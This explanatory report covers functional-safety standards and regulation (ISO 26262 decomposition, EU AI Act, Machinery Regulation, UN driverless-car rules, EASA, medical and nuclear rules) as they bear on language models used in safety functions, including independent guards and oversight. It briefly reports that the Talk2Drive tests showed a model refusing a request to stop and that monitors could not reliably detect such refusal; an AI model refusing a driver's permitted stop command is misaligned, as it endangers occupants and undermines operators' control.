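Under ASIL decomposition, ISO 26262 lets designers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each of which can fulfil it alone. Each part may then have a lower grade than the original requirement. The lowest grade is QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality control is enough and ISO 26262 sets no integrity requirement.

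| Original grade | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

A vision-language-action model might plan a car's path under the requirement that a wrong command must never steer the car out of its lane at motorway speed. This requirement is ASIL D. Splitting it into B + B would give the model an ASIL B requirement, which it cannot meet, so the designers choose D + QM. They add a steering limiter, with its own sensors and computer, that blocks any command that would take the car out of its lane. The limiter has to meet ASIL D, and the model has no integrity requirement for this hazard.

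This does not reduce the total effort much, because the limiter must satisfy the whole original requirement. The designers must also show, with the rigour of ASIL D, that the model and the limiter are independent. If the two shared a computer, for example, the model could use so much processing time that the limiter reacted too late.

Each decomposition also covers only one requirement. The limiter prevents incorrect steering, but it does nothing if the model stops sending commands as the road enters a bend. For that hazard, the car needs a second controller, also built to the full grade, that can steer through the bend by itself. Once the designers have covered every hazard, they have built a simple self-driving system that can at least bring the car to a safe stop. The model can make the journey faster or more comfortable, but it does not count towards the car's safety.

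### The case for keeping models out of safety functions

Some engineers think a language model should have no part in a safety function. Jones (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, quotes one such engineer from a mailing list discussion. The engineer knew of no prescribed measures for assessing a language model's safety integrity, and certainly none that would satisfy EN 50128, a standard for railway software, and added that developers do not understand how their models work and have not documented how the models should work.

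Ladkin similarly argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle machine learning in general, because they depend on analysing the inside of the software and a machine-learning model is a "black box". Engineers could in theory judge such a model by statistics alone, but Ladkin notes that this is controversial for safety-related software. It would also require the enormous number of failure-free hours calculated earlier.

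This position is easy to accept for the reactor, where a few lines of code already do the job better. It is harder to defend for tasks that no simple program can do. A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians, and every practical method relies on machine learning, so excluding all trained models from safety functions would keep driverless cars off ordinary streets. The case for excluding large general-purpose models is stronger, because a smaller network with a specified task can often do the same safety-related work.

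### Certifying the system around the model

Other engineers would leave the model uncertified and certify the system around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that safety is a property of a system in its environment. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By this reasoning, nobody should expect a language model to be certified on its own.

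If engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, Bloomfield and Rushby want another to compensate, such as a strongly assured guard that checks every action. The Simplex design, ASIL decomposition and level D all follow this principle. This is the most practical approach because assessors can apply the existing standards to the guard.

However, the guard's protection is limited by how well its designers understand the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft resulted from a failure to verify that software met its requirements; the accidents came from wrong or missing requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the designers had not properly dealt with the hazard that a single faulty sensor could make the flight software push the nose down. A guard around a language model could fail in the same way, like the earlier safety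 filter that took no account of a burning vehicle.

### Safety cases and models built upstream

A third group hopes that a safety case can eventually cover the model itself. In a safety case, developers state a claim, break it into smaller claims and support each with evidence. Shinde and colleagues mention UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that takes this approach instead of prescribing particular methods. ISO/PAS 8800 also asks for an assurance argument.

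Feakins and colleagues tried to build such an argument for a voice-controlled car. Their top claim concerned a language model in a particular vehicle and type of use. Under that claim they considered one hazard, steering that comes too late, which could happen because the model is slow or because it does not do what the driver intends. For the second cause they needed evidence about how the car maker selects, tests and adjusts the model, and what safeguards surround it. They had to mark parts of the argument for both causes as incomplete. The Talk2Drive tests had shown long delays and a refusal to stop, and nobody could specify how a monitor would recognise such a refusal in time.

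They trace much of the difficulty to a division of labour in which an AI company builds the model "upstream" for general use and a car maker has to assure it "downstream" in one vehicle. Car makers used to require evidence from a supplier at every stage, from collecting data to testing. With a general-purpose model, they have no control over the data or the training and little access to technical details. The AI company does not know what speeds, brakes or backup systems the car will have.

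In Bloomfield and Rushby's account of how engineers develop critical systems, the early steps define the system's surroundings, hazards and safety requirements. The supplier of a general-purpose model cannot carry out these steps because it does not know the application. The later steps, which specify how the system works and verify it, are difficult for any learned component, so the car maker is badly placed to carry them out.

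Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to the developers who build on it. A supplier could, for example, guarantee to keep a version unchanged for ten years, disclose how often the model refuses commands, and report newly discovered faults to every customer. These promises would fill some gaps in a safety case, but they would not show that the model makes the right decision in a scene nobody has tested, which is the claim that matters most for a safety function.

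Written instructions are a particularly weak substitute for such evidence. A car maker can tell the model never to refuse a request to stop, but following that instruction depends on the same model that might misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticize developers who rely on adjusting the model, comparing this approach to a fox guarding a henhouse.

### Are people certified this way?

Jones answered the objections on the mailing list with "The same can be said about humans." Nobody has a full specification of a driver, can trace a driver's decision to particular brain cells, or has tested a driver in every possible situation. The draft of IEC 61508-1 partly supports Jones. It allows for a person being part of a safety-related system, but it does not cover human factors in detail.

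When the engineer complained that supporters of language models could only appeal to expert opinion, Jones replied that the same was already true of other software. But if Bloomfield and Rushby are right that failed verification has never caused an accident in a modern aircraft, then aviation's safety record also supports the traditional methods, at least for conventional software.

The comparison with people has limits too. A driving test of less than an hour works because examiners already know a great deal about people. Someone who recognises a stop sign in sunshine will almost certainly recognise it with a sticker on it. Examiners cannot assume this of a neural network, so a short test of a model covers far less. Drivers also make mistakes at different times and places, whereas 4,000 cars with the same model can all misread a new road sign on the day it appears.

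Even so, Jones's reply shows that the standards already accept one component that nobody can inspect, the human operator, by limiting how much safety depends on that person. ISO 26262 gives a driver credit only for hazards that people can control, and a chemical plant has a pressure trip because operators sometimes fail. A language model treated the same way would get credit only for tasks on which engineers had measured its performance, and would have independent protection against its mistakes.

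## What do laws and regulators require when the model fails?

An assessor can certify that a product meets a standard, but laws and regulators determine whether a company may sell or operate it. Most binding rules do not mention language models. They require equipment to stay safe when a part fails, which means different things for a press, a car and a ventilator. The most direct official statement about language models is in non-binding guidance.

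### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other security agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals.

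The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can hallucinate. They accept other uses. In their overview of industrial networks, they typically place predictive models close to the equipment and language models in business systems, where the language models may use data copied out of the plant. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it, which means a language model can fail without operating any equipment.

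For AI that does affect equipment, the agencies ask operators to:

- set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output becomes too poor
- keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control
- make sure the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations
- plan how staff will bypass or replace it
- limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop.

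They also suggest asking suppliers whether a product works without a constant internet connection, and negotiating the right to switch off its AI features. Both would help during an outage at the supplier. None of the document's advice is legally binding.

### Do these demands fit together?

The agencies call the return to conventional or manual control a "failsafe" mechanism, but they are in effect asking for a fail-degraded or fail-operational system, because one that simply stops will disrupt operations. That is right for a city's water supply, because people need water even when the AI is wrong. In the chemical reactor, however, closing the feed protects lives, even though it disrupts production. Operators therefore have to decide which operations are critical before they can apply the guidance.

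A threshold on the AI's performance can also react slowly. Suppose a model sets the reactor's temperature target once an hour, and the plant returns to conventional control after six errors in any 100 answers. If a model update raises the error rate to 20%, the sixth error comes after about 30 hours on average, and the earlier bad targets have already reached the controller. Such a threshold can catch a gradual decline but not a single dangerous answer. The agencies also ask for safe operating limits, which can take effect immediately. The two demands are compatible if the limits protect the equipment and the performance threshold is used to decide whether the model stays in use.

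Manual control is a weaker fallback. The agencies warn that problems with an AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice, and that people who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. A plant that keeps its conventional controller ready depends less on how quickly a person can take over.

Advice is also hard to separate from a safety decision, because an operator may decide what to do based on a model's false explanation. The agencies recognise this danger and recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors. Checking takes time, so it works better for a slow rise in temperature than for a sudden leak.

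### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in road traffic management, in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and in many regulated products, such as lifts.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can disregard or override its output and can bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

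The Act therefore permits stopping, handing over control or continuing to operate. Article 14 applies to the AI system, which may be only part of the machine. On a ventilator, the stop button could disconnect the model while the ventilator kept the patient alive with a fixed breathing pattern.

Neither article names language models, but the Act elsewhere regulates "general-purpose AI models", which include them. Suppliers of these models must give technical documentation to companies that build on them, which should provide manufacturers with some of the details they otherwise lack.

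The provider of the high-risk system has to prove compliance. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a safety component takes on the provider's duties, even if another company trained the model. Providers may assess their own systems for the infrastructure uses above, but for products they follow the assessment procedure of the product's sector.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The law firm VdA places safety components of products in the later group. A model that protects an electricity network would therefore fall under the earlier date, and one that protects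 a lift under the later date. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

### Machinery

The EU's new Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, the usual default is for the machine to stop. Most machines need an emergency stop that works without creating additional risks. If the control system has a fault, the machine must still stop on command and must not drop what it is holding, such as the heavy part in the earlier robot arm example.

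A lost network connection must not cause a dangerous situation. A manufacturer that uses a hosted language model therefore has to plan for outages, even if the model has no safety function.

The regulation does not name language models, but it covers systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Such a system must keep the machine within its defined task and space. If it performs a safety function, the manufacturer must have an outside body assess it. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the regulation covers a frozen language model, which developed its behaviour during training but no longer changes.

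Machine makers also have to check how the two EU laws overlap. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists machinery as a special case under the amended AI Act, so the Act's general rules for products may not apply to machinery unchanged.

### Driverless cars

A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the rules in two forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a UN agreement based on approving vehicles before sale, and would take effect in early 2027 under the usual UN procedure. The Global Technical Regulation gives countries, including the United States, a basis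 for national rules.

Under the proposed technical regulation for automated driving, the manufacturer has to prove that the system is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a summary of the proposal, lists four requirements: a safety management system, tests in simulation and on tracks and roads, a safety case, and monitoring after the cars go into service. The January draft used a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules apply to the driving system as a whole and do not single out language models.

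When the system cannot continue, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, which the UN calls a "mitigated risk condition". How it gets there can depend on whether anyone is available to drive. Under an older UN regulation for automated lane keeping, No. 157, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 120 km/h one second apart, this limit would give the driver behind about 172 metres to stop, 30 more than needed.

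GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April proposal by the engineering society SAE on when manufacturers must report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition. SAE reasoned that the draft rules required no such report if the car reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. On that reading, a robotaxi that stopped on an overpass in Wuhan would not have to be reported as such a failure, although other reporting duties might still apply. UN experts plan at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029, which could close this gap.

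### Aircraft

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to keep flying after a fault. European and US rules for large aircraft do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. They also require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean fewer than about one per billion flight hours. These rules apply to a language model like any other equipment, but regulators have not settled what evidence they would accept that a model meets them.

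The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Does not deal with the AI directly |
| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Makes the decision |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees the AI and can override it |
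| 3 | Operates largely by itself | Has a limited role or none |

LeRAAT, the research assistant for airline pilots, would be at Level 1. At Level 2, pilots would have to notice and correct the AI's wrong actions. EASA stresses that a human "in the loop" also needs training, alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover.

At Level 3, there may be nobody ready to do this. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest concept paper, describes two proposed solutions. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the human monitor. Both depend on recognising the failure, so they face the detection problems described earlier, but delegated oversight avoids waiting for a person.

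EASA's treatment of language models is still provisional. Its formal proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Its June 2026 concept paper includes language models and, mefby reports, allows cautious use of off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. EASA (2026) accepted comments on that paper until 12 August. Neither document is binding. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for each area of aviation.

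EASA's early limits on machine learning could rule out language models for the most dangerous jobs in aviation. Aviation engineers grade equipment from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component that needs grade A or B. EASA also limits early applications to models trained before installation by supervised learning on labelled data, whereas developers train language models largely on unlabelled text. A manufacturer cannot lower a component's grade just by placing it inside a larger system.

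The concept paper would allow some relief for AI that makes flying safer overall. Mefby describes a possible reduction of one grade, but never for the most catastrophic failures. The relief would account for the deaths that can result from refusing a useful system, but it would require convincing evidence of the benefit, which is hard to collect for rare accidents.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead of a complete set of rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network (not a language model) that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot makes the final decision, so the function needs only grade D. Collins and the FAA used this application to agree on the evidence required. The FAA plans to begin with models that do not change after installation.

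Manufacturers still lack the common standard they need for machine learning. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing one, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but by late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

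### Medical devices

IEC 60601, a family of standards for medical electrical equipment, requires that a single fault not create an unacceptable risk. It also protects "essential performance", meaning the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. For a ventilator, that includes delivering air or raising an alarm when ventilation goes outside its limits. The alarm matters because a nurse may have to ventilate the patient by hand if the machine fails completely.

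One part of the family, IEC 60601-1-10, covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on such devices in 2023. Both refer to a fallback mode, which the device enters when it can no longer control the treatment safely. The right fallback depends on the treatment, even when the same kind of model has failed. A ventilator could return to a fixed breathing pattern and call for help. An insulin pump might reduce or suspend the dose, because too much insulin can quickly become dangerous.

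These documents do not name language models as a special case. The manufacturer has to show that the complete device is safe and effective, and cannot leave this to the company that supplied the model. FDA guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use other methods, but an application is usually easier to support if it follows a recognised standard.

US law also lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan for modifying the device and testing each new version. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A supplier's unannounced update to a hosted model would be unlikely to fit such a plan.

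### Nuclear plants

In an emergency, a nuclear plant has to stop the chain reaction and keep cooling the core. US design criteria require the system that shuts down the reactor to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or is disconnected. They also require that system to be separate from the ordinary control system, so that a control fault does not disable the shutdown system.

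Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel continues to produce heat. A reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power produces roughly 180 megawatts immediately after shutdown and about 12 megawatts a day later. The cooling must therefore be fail-operational even though the shutdown is fail-safe. A language model could advise on maintenance without affecting shutdown or cooling, but if it controlled the cooling, a stop button would not be an adequate fallback.

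The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. They recommend considering how independently the AI acts and how serious the consequences of its failure would be. The paper is not binding and does not replace existing safety requirements. The company applying for a licence or operating the plant still has to convince its regulator.

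### Comparison by sector

| Sector and main rule | Is there a safe stopped state? | Default on failure | Are language models named? | Who must prove compliance? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure: joint guidance | Depends on the process | Continue with conventional or manual control | Yes | Nobody | Voluntary |
| High-risk AI: EU AI Act | Depends on the use | Stop, hand over or use a backup | Not in the articles on failure | Provider | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
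| Machinery: EU Machinery Regulation | Usually | Stop without creating new dangers | No | Manufacturer, with an outside assessor in some cases | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| Driverless cars: UN rules | Yes, if the car can reach a suitable place | Continue to a controlled stop, sometimes after asking a driver to take over | No | Manufacturer | Adopted in June 2026 |
| Aircraft: existing rules and EASA proposals | Not in flight | Continue, with a pilot or independent system able to intervene | In the concept paper | Company seeking approval | Existing rules in force; AI rules in preparation |
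| Medical devices: IEC 60601 and FDA guidance | Depends on the treatment | Enter a suitable fallback mode and raise an alarm | Not as a special case | Manufacturer | In use; FDA guidance is not binding |
| Nuclear plants: US design criteria and joint AI paper | Yes, if cooling continues | Stop the reaction and keep cooling | Not in the design criteria | Applicant or plant operator | Criteria in force; AI paper is not binding |

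The required defaults differ mostly because machines have different safe states. A press can stop where it is, so its rules start from an emergency stop. Stopping a car, aircraft or ventilator suddenly can be dangerous, so their rules rely on fallbacks that keep working.

Who checks the safety evidence depends on the sector, because lawmakers built these rules on each sector's existing procedures. The AI Act lets a provider assess its own safety component for an electricity network, even though the network may have no safe stopped state. A press can stop safely, but the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment if a self-evolving system performs its safety function. The same language model could therefore need an independent assessment in one use and only the company's own assessment in another.
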